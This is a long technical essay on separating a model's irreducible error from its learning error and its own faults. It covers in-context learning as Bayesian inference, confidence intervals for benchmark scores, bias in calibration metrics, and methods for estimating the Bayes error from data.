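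The proof compares the optimal learner with a predictor that is given θ. At each step, the expected difference in their log losses is a KL divergence. Averaged over tasks, this divergence equals the information that the next item carries about θ beyond what the earlier items revealed. Summed over all steps, the learner's expected extra loss from lacking θ therefore equals the information that the whole sequence carries about θ.

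For the coins, the irreducible error is 0.5 nats per flip. Ten flips provide 0.854 nats of information about θ, so the learning error averages 0.085 nats per prediction. It falls from 0.193 nats on the first flip to 0.042 on the tenth. Because the average over the sequence is about twice the error at the end, an evaluator has to say which one they are reporting.

Jeon and colleagues call the information term "estimation error", although it doesn't include any loss caused by an actual model's faults. They account for those faults in a separate lemma, which shows that any other predictor's loss exceeds the optimal learner's by the shortfall, the average KL divergence of its predictions from the optimal learner's.

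The learning error can be split further into error about the structure that documents share and error about the rule specific to each document. Every training document gives a language model evidence about the shared structure, so the first part shrinks as documents accumulate. Only the current document reveals its own rule, so after very long training, nearly all of the remaining learning error comes from the shortness of the prompt. If a prompt of T items follows one of N possible rules, this remaining error is at most (log N)/T per item, which is 0.07 nats for a thousand rules and 100 items.

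Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use squared loss. Each prompt contains noisy values of an unknown function, and the model must predict the function at a new input. They write the risk as a sum of two terms:

- *posterior variance*: the variance of the function's value at the new input, given the examples
- *Bayes gap*: the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the optimal learner's

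These are the unavoidable learning error and the shortfall. The sum does not include the floor because the formula measures error against the function itself, not its noisy values. In the coin example, the formula would give 1/72 for the unavoidable learning error and 1/360 for the shortfall, and omit the floor of 1/6.

Wakayama and Suzuki call the posterior variance "irreducible", meaning that no change to the model can reduce it while the prompt stays the same. They also point out that a longer prompt reduces it. In the coin example, it falls from 1/12 with no flips to 1/72 with ten, while the floor stays at 1/6. A reader who took "irreducible" in its usual sense would wrongly conclude that more examples could not help.

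The experiments used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and prompts from a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. They compared it with two optimal learners, one that was given the kind of function and one that had to infer it. The extra error from not knowing the kind of function almost disappeared after a few examples. With enough training, the transformer closely matched the learner that had to infer the kind. The Bayes gap depended on both the number and the length of the training prompts. A formula using both explained 91% of its variation, while formulas using only one explained 3% or less.

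### A task with no noise

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured how far small networks fell short of the optimal learner on artificial tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". These tasks have an exact formula for the optimal learner's answer and far too many possible rules for a network to memorise.

In the simplest task, the rule is a random permutation of 20 symbols. The network sees input–output pairs one at a time and must predict each new symbol's output before seeing that output. The rule has no noise, so a predictor that knew the permutation would never be wrong, and the Bayes error is zero. All of the optimal learner's uncertainty is therefore unavoidable learning error.

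Before the kth pair, the learner has seen k − 1 outputs, none of which can occur again. The other V − k + 1 of the V symbols are equally likely, so the entropy of the kth output is log₂(V − k + 1) bits.

| Pair to predict | Outputs still possible | Entropy (bits) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 4.32 | 5% |
| 2nd | 19 | 4.25 | 5.3% |
| 11th | 10 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 18th | 3 | 1.58 | 33% |
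| 19th | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |

Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly write that the entropy "shrinks by one bit whenever a mapping is revealed". The kth pair removes log₂((V − k + 1)/(V − k)) bits, which is 0.07 for the first pair and reaches one bit only at the nineteenth. If each pair removed one bit, no uncertainty would remain after five pairs.

Over the first 19 predictions, even a perfect learner is right only 14% of the time. A predictor that already knows the mapping is right 100% of the time, so someone who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the learner had failed.

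The main network was a transformer with 2.7 million parameters. It was trained to minimise the log loss of the next output, with a fresh mapping for every training sequence. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the optimal learner minimises this loss over all tasks. Training therefore pushes a network towards the optimal learner, though the theorem does not guarantee that the network can reach it.

This learner's predictions were very close to the optimal learner's. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the formula's value by an average of 0.003 bits. For symbols it had not yet seen, the KL divergence between its predictions and the optimal learner's was 0.00082 nats, and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) was 0.027.

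The exact KL figure is uncertain. The paper labels it as running from the model to the optimum, the reverse of the direction that gives excess log loss. In the labelled direction, it would be infinite if the network gave any probability to an output already used, as networks of this kind nearly always do. The researchers presumably calculated the other direction or adjusted the zeros. The figure is also too small to be consistent with the total variation distance reported beside it, because an average KL of 0.00082 nats implies an average distance of at most 0.020. But even a KL twice as large would be tiny next to the unavoidable learning error, which averages 2.2 nats over the first 19 predictions.

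A simpler type of network with about as many parameters received the same examples but had no attention mechanism for relating them to each other. It missed the correct entropy by 1.85 bits. The optimal learner needs only those examples, so the error came from the network rather than from a lack of information in the examples.

In another task, the network is given six noisy outputs of an unknown random linear function and predicts a seventh. The transformer's KL divergence from the optimal prediction was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for the simpler network. Both figures exclude the error due to noise and the error that comes from having only six examples to learn from.

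### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the mapping task, the kind of rule was fixed. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the kind of rule uncertain too. In most of its tasks, the rule comes with equal probability from either a small structured class or the set of all one-to-one mappings, and the learner must infer which.

One structured class consists of the rotations of 16 symbols, which add a fixed number to the input and wrap around after 15. Any single pair fits some rotation, so it gives no evidence about the class. A second pair always fits the same rotation if the rule is a rotation, but only one time in 15 if the rule is an arbitrary mapping. The optimal learner's probability for the rotation class is 0.50 after one matching pair, 0.94 after two and 0.995 after three. After three pairs, its prediction for a new input has an entropy of 0.06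 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a learner that never considers rotations.

The researchers trained transformers of about 2.8 million parameters on symbols whose meaning either stayed fixed or changed in every task. When the order of the relabelled symbols mattered, a header gave that order. The table shows the average entropy error in bits.

| Structured class | Fixed meanings | Changing meanings |
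|---|---|---|
| Involutions (if a goes to b, then b goes to a) | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions against three-symbol loops | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Multiplication by a constant, modulo 17 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Affine rules (ax + b, modulo 17) | 1.11 | failed (no figure given) |
| Polynomials of degree 2 to 5, modulo 17 | 1.05–1.42 | not reported |

The networks did well when they only had to notice that a symbol had appeared before, and they could learn simple arithmetic on symbols with fixed meanings. When the meanings changed, they failed on rotations, even though the header contained everything the optimal learner needed. With arbitrary labels that stayed the same across all tasks, the error was only 0.009 bits, so arbitrary labels were not the problem by themselves. A network could learn to read the header perfectly, but one that had to read it and then add a number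 got only 18.6% of answers right, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Larger networks didn't help with these failures. With changing meanings, the rotation error was still 1.17 bits at 316 million parameters. On affine rules, a network nine times the original size had the same error as the original. Lack of capacity is therefore an unlikely cause, but training might still be able to find the solution. Dalal and colleagues note that they did not try the gradual curriculum and extended training that had helped with rotations.

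The researchers also gave the involution task to five commercial language models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times the small transformer's 0.011. The researchers call this gap directional, meaning that its sign is probably right but its size is unreliable, and they have good reasons. The small transformer had trained on this kind of task, while the language models had not. The researchers could also read all of the transformer's probabilities, but for the OpenAI models they saw only the top five and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outputs. For Claude and Gemini, they had to estimate the probabilities from only 20 sampled answers. If a model spread its probability evenly over 13 outputs, the entropy calculated from 20 samples would be about 0.5 bits too low on average.

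The prompt for the language models specified that the function was one-to-one, but not that half of the functions were involutions. The optimal learner in the comparison had this information, so part of the gap comes from missing information rather than poor learning.

### Right uncertainty, wrong answers

Many of these results compare entropies, but two predictions can have the same entropy and still disagree completely. In the mapping task, ten outputs have been used and ten are still unused before the eleventh prediction. A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten used outputs would have the right entropy, 3.32 bits, but would always be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which is why they also report KL divergence.

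For example, among the five commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error, 0.55 bits, but the largest error in the probability it implicitly gave to the involution class, 0.50. Its level of uncertainty was about right, even though it had not identified the kind of rule.

A learner can match the optimal learner's next prediction and still hold different beliefs. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesBench* that a model's probability for the next coin flip reveals only the mean of its beliefs about the coin. After five heads in ten flips, the optimal learner for the uniform machine gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone convinced that the coin is fair. But the optimal learner gives a probability of 0.269 that the next two flips will both be heads, while the person gives 0.25.

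### Optimal for which tasks?

The optimal learner needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the rules it might face. The best report after the same flips depends on the prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for a family of priors called Beta distributions, in which the best report after k heads in n flips is (α + k)/(α + β + n). The uniform machine has α = β = 1. A machine with α = β = 10 makes coins closer to fair, with probabilities of heads that have a standard deviation of 0.11 around one half.

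| Coins the machine makes | Unavoidable learning error after ten flips | Shortfall of (k + 1)/12 | Shortfall of the raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0139 | 0 | 0.0028 |
| Close to fair (α = β = 10) | 0.0079 | 0.0089 | 0.0159 |
| All exactly fair | 0 | 0.0174 | 0.0250 |

The learner that reports (k + 1)/12 follows the same rule in every row. That rule is optimal for the uniform machine, but with the fair coins its entire excess is shortfall, because the optimal learner always reports 1/2 and has no excess.

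A shortfall can therefore come from a wrong prior or from poor use of the examples. Gupta and colleagues tried to separate these causes in several small open language models. Before seeing any coin flips, every model leaned towards heads. As flips accumulated, the models' probabilities moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining deviation to the priors. But the best fit assumed that the models gave older flips less weight. Discounting older flips wastes evidence if the coin's bias stays constant, but helps if the bias shifts halfway through, as it did in one of their tests.

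Samanta and colleagues found larger faults in the updating itself. They showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips and compared their answers with (k + 1)/(n + 2). Small models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The coins had biases of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so the reference was not optimal. This could matter after a few flips, but after 100 almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same answer, so the choice of reference cannot explain large errors that remain.

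In another task, predicting film ratings, Samanta and colleagues gave the language models only the average ratings for each type of user, while the reference used the full distribution. They therefore treat the reference as an upper bound on performance, which a model could fall short of without making any mistake.

Jeon and colleagues prove that, under log loss, a wrong prior increases the total loss by at most the KL divergence of the assumed prior from the true one, however long the sequence. If a learner assumes the uniform machine when the coins are close to fair, this bound is 0.80 nats, or an average of at most 0.008 nats per flip over 100 flips. The bound is infinite, and therefore uninformative, if the assumed prior rules out something that can happen.

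A small shortfall on one set of tasks also doesn't guarantee a small shortfall on another. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict both the value and the uncertainty of noisy linear functions. The networks were close to optimal on functions like those in training, but did not always behave like the optimal learner when the researchers changed the distribution of functions. These results are a good reason not to treat near-optimal performance as evidence that a network carries out Bayesian inference, as some earlier papers had.

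An evaluator can avoid choosing a prior by using the minimax risk, the lowest excess loss that a learner can guarantee on every coin. For ten flips under squared loss, it is 1/(4(1 + √10)²), or 0.0144, only slightly above the 0.0139 average for the uniform machine. But if the coins are mostly close to fair, this figure is nearly twice the true unavoidable learning error, so an evaluator who used it would attribute too much of a learner's error to the limited number of flips.

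Dai and colleagues chose one fixed set of weights for each type of paper in ProbabilityBench, so a predictor that knew how they generated the cases would already know the rule and have zero learning error. Calculating how much of a model's divergence is unavoidable with 25 examples requires a distribution over the weights that the committee might have used, which ProbabilityBench does not yet provide. Two reasonable distributions could split the same score differently between the model's faults and the limits of the examples.

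## Allowing for the sampling noise of the test set

An evaluator has to measure a model's excess error before dividing it between the model's faults and the limits of its examples, and has only a finite test set to measure it with. In the ProbabilityBench peer-review world with novelty withheld, the Bayes error is exactly 0.091, so no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 90.9%, but a model's score on 500 cases is a much less exact measure of its expected accuracy.

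If a predictor has true accuracy a and the N test cases are independent, the standard error of its score (the score's standard deviation over repeated test sets) is √(a(1 − a)/N). For the best predictor this is √(0.909 × 0.091/500) = 0.0129, or about 1.3 points. Its score falls between about 88.4% and 93.4% on 95% of test sets, and it exceeds 90.9%, the theoretical maximum for true accuracy, on roughly half of them.

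A weaker model can also score above the maximum, and one with a true accuracy of 88.9% does so on about one test set in 13. A score of 94% is harder to attribute to luck, because even the best predictor scores that high on fewer than 1% of test sets. After such a score, the evaluator should check whether the test answers have leaked or the error floor is wrong.

If a lucky score exceeds the maximum, the estimated excess is negative. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would bias the estimates upward, even though the true excess cannot be negative. The best predictor, whose true excess is zero, would then have an average estimated excess of 0.5 points.

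### Error bars that are wide enough

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, with the standard error calculated using the score in place of the true accuracy a. This works well with thousands of independent questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of simulated tests.

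The usual intervals fail worst when the score is close to 0 or 100%, which matters for tasks with a low Bayes error. In the peer-review world with no facts withheld, the Bayes error is 0.034, so the best predictor has a true accuracy of 96.6%. On about 3% of 100-case test sets, it gets every case right. The usual interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. The Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian intervals, runs from 96.3% to 100% and includes it.

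Both formulas assume independent questions. Many language-model tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The standard correction adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster

Here sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall score. If every cluster has m questions and the scores within it have correlation ρ, the variance of s̄ grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 passages with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 500 questions give about as much precision as 180 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.3 points to 2.2.

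In simulations reported in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected one. Evaluators can also estimate the error by resampling the data, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, provided they resample whole clusters. With little data, even the corrected formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

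Language models add another source of noise, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this *prediction noise* from the *data noise* that comes from which questions are in the test. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. Asking a model about one manuscript a thousand times gives no new information about how often committees accept such papers, so an evaluator who counted the answers as a thousand cases would get an interval that is far too narrow.

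The right interval also depends on the claim. The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Population accuracy needs a wider interval, and two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the population. A comparison with the Bayes error should use population accuracy, because the Bayes error is an average over the population.

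### Counting only the disagreements

On an artificial task, the evaluator can run the best predictor on the same 500 cases as the model. Where the two predict the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between their scores. With two classes, exactly one is right wherever they disagree.

Let D be 1 when only the best predictor is right, −1 when only the model is right and 0 when they agree. Suppose they disagree on 4% of cases. Then D² averages 0.04, and the variance of D is 0.04 minus the square of the true gap, so at most 0.04. If both are scored on the same 500 cases, the standard error of the gap is at most √(0.04/500), or 0.9 points. If the evaluator had scored them on separate sets of 500 cases, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points.

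The size of the gap depends on how clear-cut the disputed cases are. If the better label has a probability of 0.7 in each of them, choosing the other label raises the probability of error by 0.4, and the true gap is 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A typical test would then have 20 disagreements, with the best predictor right in 14 and the model in 6. Two equally good predictors would split 20 disagreements at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the result is suggestive at most. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% probability at the usual 5% level would take roughly 1,200 cases.

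Pairing also works for two ordinary models, although the benefit varies. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Mandujano Reyes found less benefit when comparing six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five of the fifteen comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing, and only three were after correcting for the number of comparisons.

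Correcting the significance threshold matters whenever an evaluator compares many models. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons reduced this to 4%.

### Why the irreducible term cancels

On real data nobody has the best predictor's answers, but an evaluator can still learn which of two models is closer to the true probabilities. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, start from the usual split of squared loss, in which a model that reports p₁ has an expected loss of E[η(1 − η)] + E[(p₁ − η)²]. The first term does not depend on the model, so it disappears when we subtract the expected loss of a model that reports p₂:

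E[(Y − p₁)² − (Y − p₂)²] = E[(p₁ − η)²] − E[(p₂ − η)²]

Everything on the left is observable. The evaluator can therefore estimate the difference between two excess errors without estimating η or the floor.

The irreducible term would cancel on average even if each model had its own test set from the same population, but its random fluctuations would not. Expanding the squares for a single case shows what pairing adds:

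(Y − p₁)² − (Y − p₂)² = p₁² − p₂² − 2Y(p₁ − p₂)

The label now appears only multiplied by p₁ − p₂, so its randomness at a given input contributes a variance of 4(p₁ − p₂)²η(1 − η). This is small when the models' predicted probabilities are similar.

For example, suppose η is 0.7 in each of 500 cases, and one model always predicts 0.8 and the other 0.7. Their expected squared losses are 0.22 and 0.21, so the true difference is 0.01. The standard error of the difference would be 0.015, larger than the difference, if each model were tested on a separate set of 500 cases, but it is 0.004 if both are tested on the same cases. Nakatani and Hashimoto calculate the standard error for shared cases from the data, as the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences divided by √N.

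Because the floor cancels in a paired comparison, the difference carries no information about the floor's level. Excesses of 0.02 and 0.01 over the floor give the same difference as excesses of 0.12 and 0.11, so the comparison alone cannot show whether the better model is close to the floor. The interval for the difference applies only to the two fixed models. A comparison of the methods that produced them must also account for random variation in the training sample, by repeating the whole training procedure on each resampled data set.

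### Removing the luck of the labels

If the evaluator knows η, they can replace realised accuracy with expected accuracy, which cannot exceed the best predictor's on the same inputs. The per-case variance of realised accuracy is the average of η(1 − η), which comes from chance in the labels, plus the variance across inputs of the chosen label's probability. For the best predictor on types A, B and C from the opening example, the two parts are 0.149 and 0.017. Using expected accuracy removes the first part, about 90% of the total, so with 500 cases the standard error falls from 1.8 percentage points to 0.6.

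The table gives the standard error of the gap for the model that differs from the best choice on 4% of 500 cases. The better label again has a probability of 0.7 in each of those cases, so the true gap is 1.6 points.

| What the evaluator compares | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Realised accuracies on separate test sets | 1.89 |
| The model's realised accuracy and the known maximum of 90.9% | 1.38 |
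| Realised accuracies on the same cases | 0.89 |
| Expected accuracies on the same cases | 0.35 |

Only the last method would usually detect the gap with 500 cases.

Dai and colleagues scored several methods both ways in ProbabilityBench. These included logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and an AI agent that wrote a prediction program, each working from 50 labelled examples. In peer review and credit risk, the methods' expected accuracy fell furthest below the maximum where the Bayes error was lowest, so a low Bayes error did not mean that these methods came close to it.

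Realised and expected accuracy can also move in opposite directions, because a choice that matches an unlikely outcome raises realised accuracy and lowers expected accuracy. Agents that had been given the test answers could score 100% on realised accuracy, while their average expected accuracy stayed below the maximum. At a Bayes error of 0.091, the best predictor would get all 500 cases right about twice in 10²¹ tests, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a perfect score.

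### Calibration errors that never reach zero

Test-sampling error averages to zero for accuracy and for differences in loss, but not for many measures of calibration error, which are positive on average even for the true probabilities.

The most common of these is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by reported probability, takes the absolute difference between the average report and the share of cases with label 1 in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a bin has 50 cases, each with a true probability of 0.2, and the model correctly reports 0.2. The observed share has a standard error of 0.057. Over many such bins, the signed differences average to zero, but the absolute differences average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard errors, or 0.045. Adding more bins of this size does not reduce this average, but increasing the number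 of cases per bin to 500 reduces it to 0.014.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. For a true error e and a normally distributed estimate with standard error σ, the average absolute estimate is

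σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/2σ²) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

The bias is largest at e = 0 and shrinks once e is well above σ. In one of their examples, a true error of 0.010 produces an average estimate of 0.025, while a true error of 0.045 produces 0.047. Small groups have larger standard errors, so a model can appear worse calibrated for a minority of patients even when its true calibration error is the same for every group.

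Several methods correct for sampling noise in the test set. Sadatsafavi and colleagues removed the most bias by estimating the true errors that would, on average, produce the observed errors. When there was little bias to remove, this could slightly increase the typical error of the estimate. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates the miscalibration on one part of the data and measures it on another, where a poor estimate can only lower the result. Corrected values can fall slightly below zero, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), but tests that use the uncorrected value reject well-calibrated models too often.

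Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, makes the problem worse. Dai and colleagues formed groups such as theoretical papers of narrow significance, divided each into ten probability bins, and multiplied each bin's average error by the bin's share of all cases. Their score is the largest absolute value among up to 540 of these products in peer review and 460 in credit risk. Taking the largest adds another bias. When the true error is zero, a single estimate is on average 0.8 standard errors from zero, but the largest of 100 independent estimates is about 2.7 away.

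In both worlds, Dai and colleagues estimated a positive multicalibration error for the true probabilities at every sample size they tried, although the real error is exactly zero. The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew, and a constant prediction still scored much worse than logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples. The measure can therefore detect a large fault, but a small positive score is not evidence of a fault. On an artificial task, the evaluator can score the true probabilities with the same groups, bins and labels to see how much error noise alone produces.

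## Estimating the best possible error from ordinary labelled data

On an artificial task, the evaluator knows the best possible loss and can subtract it from the model's loss, but with ordinary data, the evaluator has to estimate the best possible loss, usually from a single label per input.

Any model's error on fresh test cases gives an upper bound on the Bayes error, apart from test-sampling error. A lower bound is much harder to get, because a method has to assume something about how η changes from one input to the next.

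### Comparing neighbours' labels

If two cases have exactly the same input and independent labels, the labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18% when η is 0.9. The disagreement rate therefore gives some information about the noise, even if nobody can work out η for a single case.

Real datasets rarely contain identical inputs, so the oldest method uses similar ones. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance, finds each case's nearest neighbour among the other cases, and counts how often the two labels differ. The result is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest known case. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give its limit as the sample grows:

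L_NN = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))]

In the 1960s, Tom Cover and Peter Hart proved that this limit is at most twice the Bayes error, L*. The argument is short. Let m be the error of the best answer at an input, which is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The two labels then differ with probability 2m(1 − m). This is at least m, because 1 − m is at least one half, so L_NN is at least L*. Also, the mean of m² is at least the square of the mean of m, so L_NN is at most 2L*(1 − L*). Solving for L* gives

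(1 − √(1 − 2L_NN))/2 ≤ L* ≤ L_NN

If the limiting nearest-neighbour error is 0.18, the Bayes error is between (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.18))/2 = 0.10 and 0.18. It is 0.10 if the best prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong in every case, and 0.18 if either label is equally likely in 36% of cases and the rest are certain. Nearest neighbours have different labels 18% of the time in both situations, so a larger sample would not narrow the range.

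Using more neighbours narrows the range for the Bayes error. The three-neighbour rule takes a majority vote, and its limiting error is at most 1.316 times the Bayes error. For types A, B and C from the opening example, the one-neighbour limit is 0.298, which puts the Bayes error between 0.182 and 0.298. The three-neighbour limit is 0.255, which narrows the range to between 0.194 and 0.255. The true value is 0.21. The three-neighbour limit also equals the expected error of the learner trained on three labels per type. For larger odd k, the k-neighbour limit exceeds the Bayes error by at most about 0.40/√k.

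All of these are limits, however, and in a finite sample the neighbours are some distance away. If η is the probability at one input and η′ at the other, the labels differ with probability

η(1 − η) + η′(1 − η′) + (η − η′)²

The last term is never negative, so the distance to the neighbours usually makes the estimate too high, sometimes so high that even the lower end of the range is above the true Bayes error. Using more neighbours makes this worse because the extra ones are further away.

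With a single input, the distance to the nearest neighbour can have a tiny effect on the error. In an example from Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, the input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, η(x) = x, and the expected nearest-neighbour error approaches a limit of 1/3 as examples are added. It is 0.344 with ten examples and within 0.0002 of the limit with a hundred. With dozens of inputs, this distance can affect the error more than any other factor.

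### Halving the squared difference

For numerical outcomes, the same idea gives a direct estimate of the lowest possible expected squared loss. If two independent outcomes at the same input each have variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ². Half the squared difference therefore averages σ², which is the lowest possible expected loss at that input. Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026) state this identity for outcomes with several components in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*.

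Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, turn it into an estimator by pairing each case i with a nearby case j(i):

estimated floor = (1/2n) × sum of (Yᵢ − Yⱼ₍ᵢ₎)²

Suppose the outcome is tomorrow's temperature, which varies around its conditional mean with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 9. If the conditional means of two paired days differ by 2 degrees, half the squared difference between their outcomes averages 9 + 2²/2 = 11, which is again too high. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when the labels disagree and 0 when they agree, so this estimator is half the disagreement rate.

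Ordinary nearest neighbours also cause a problem because one case may be the nearest neighbour of many others, which gives its outcome too much influence. Devroye and colleagues rearrange the pairs so that every case serves as a neighbour exactly once, which at most quadruples the total squared distance. The only remaining bias is half the average squared difference in conditional means.

A more obvious method is to fit a model to half the data and use its average squared error on the other half. This estimate is also biased upwards, by the model's excess error. In three or more dimensions, its guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than that of the paired differences. This is surprising, since predicting by copying a neighbour's outcome gives twice the lowest possible squared error, even with unlimited data. The rate is slower because a good prediction at one input requires averaging many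 neighbours to remove their noise, and some of those neighbours are far away. The floor is a single average over the whole dataset, so the noise in individual pairs mostly cancels and each case needs only one close neighbour.

Devroye and colleagues wanted to use estimates of the best possible error to choose inputs before building a model. They show that scoring inputs one at a time can mislead, using an example in which the outcome is a weighted sum of three correlated inputs.

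| Inputs used | Lowest possible mean squared error |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.688 |
| Second only | 0.590 |
| Third only | 0.188 |
| First and second | 0.039 |
| First and third | 0.125 |
| Second and third | 0.157 |

The two inputs with the highest Bayes error individually can have the lowest as a pair, and vice versa. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the Bayes error for each set of inputs as a whole, which means working in more dimensions.

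### Measuring the overlap between classes

The Bayes error can also be read as the amount by which two classes overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the classes, and f₁(x) and f₂(x) the densities of their inputs. At each input the best rule is wrong about whichever class is rarer there, so the Bayes error is the integral of the smaller of p₁f₁(x) and p₂f₂(x). Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, write this exactly in terms of an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. An equivalent form of their expression is

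L* = average over class 2 of min(p₁U(x), p₂), where U(x) = f₁(x)/f₂(x)

Their basic estimator works as follows.

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around a class 2 case.
2. Count the cases of each class inside the ball.
3. Divide the class 1 count by the class 2 count, correcting for the sizes of the two samples. This estimates U.
4. Put the estimate into the formula, and average over the cases.

When the two classes are equally common and have equal sample sizes, a ball with three class 1 cases and five class 2 cases gives U = 0.6 and contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A ball with eight class 1 cases and four class 2 cases gives U = 2 and contributes 0.5, the maximum. Noshad and colleagues also define a version that treats the classes symmetrically by averaging over the cases of both.

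The estimate depends heavily on the radius. If every ball is so small that it contains only its own centre, the estimated ratio is zero everywhere and so is the estimated Bayes error. If every ball covers the whole dataset, the estimate is the error of always choosing the more common class. A large radius usually makes the estimate too high because it blurs the classes together. A small radius tends to make it too low because the counts are noisy, and overestimating the ratio adds nothing once the contribution reaches its maximum.

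Noshad and colleagues prove that the estimate converges if both densities stay between two positive constants and change smoothly. To make it converge faster, they combine ratios measured at several radii. For example, if the bias in the ratio is b at radius 1 and 2b at radius 2, doubling the first ratio and subtracting the second cancels the bias. In d dimensions they cancel d such terms, and the typical error then falls as n^−1/2 regardless of d.

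This result requires densities with at least d derivatives, so the requirement gets stricter with every added input. The cancelling weights can also be large, which amplifies the noise in the counts. With radii of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in three dimensions, the weights are 4, −6, 4 and −1, and with eleven equally spaced radii in ten dimensions, the largest is 462. Noshad and colleagues therefore choose the smallest weights that satisfy the conditions, and using more radii allows smaller weights.

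Earlier methods estimated only bounds on the Bayes error. A popular choice was the Henze–Penrose divergence, D, which gives an upper bound of 2p₁p₂(1 − D). This equals the limiting nearest-neighbour error, and the usual lower bound equals the lower end of the Cover–Hart range, so estimating D gives the same range. According to *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018), summing such bounds over pairs of classes can give a loose bound and is too slow for large datasets with many classes.

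### Computing the floor of a fitted distribution

Neighbourhood methods are badly suited to images because even a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers, and any two pictures are far apart. Theisen and colleagues therefore approximated the true distribution and calculated the exact Bayes error of the approximation.

Researchers have fitted invertible networks to real image datasets. These networks turn Gaussian points into pictures without changing the Bayes error. The Gaussian classes have different centres but share one covariance matrix, so the boundaries between them are flat and the Bayes error is practical to compute even in thousands of dimensions. The result applies to the real pictures only if the network has learned their distribution well.

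Theisen and colleagues applied this to eleven image datasets and listed the lowest published error beside each estimate. These are four of them.

| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Lowest published error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

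For six of the eleven datasets, a classifier had already achieved an error below the estimated minimum. Luck in the test set could explain a gap as small as the one for Fashion-MNIST, but not the estimate for CIFAR-10, which was eight times too high. Theisen and colleagues point out that the networks fitted CIFAR-10 poorly, probably because there were too few training images. For the datasets with the best fit, their estimates ranked the tasks in the same order as the published errors, but two of those estimates were still above an error already achieved.

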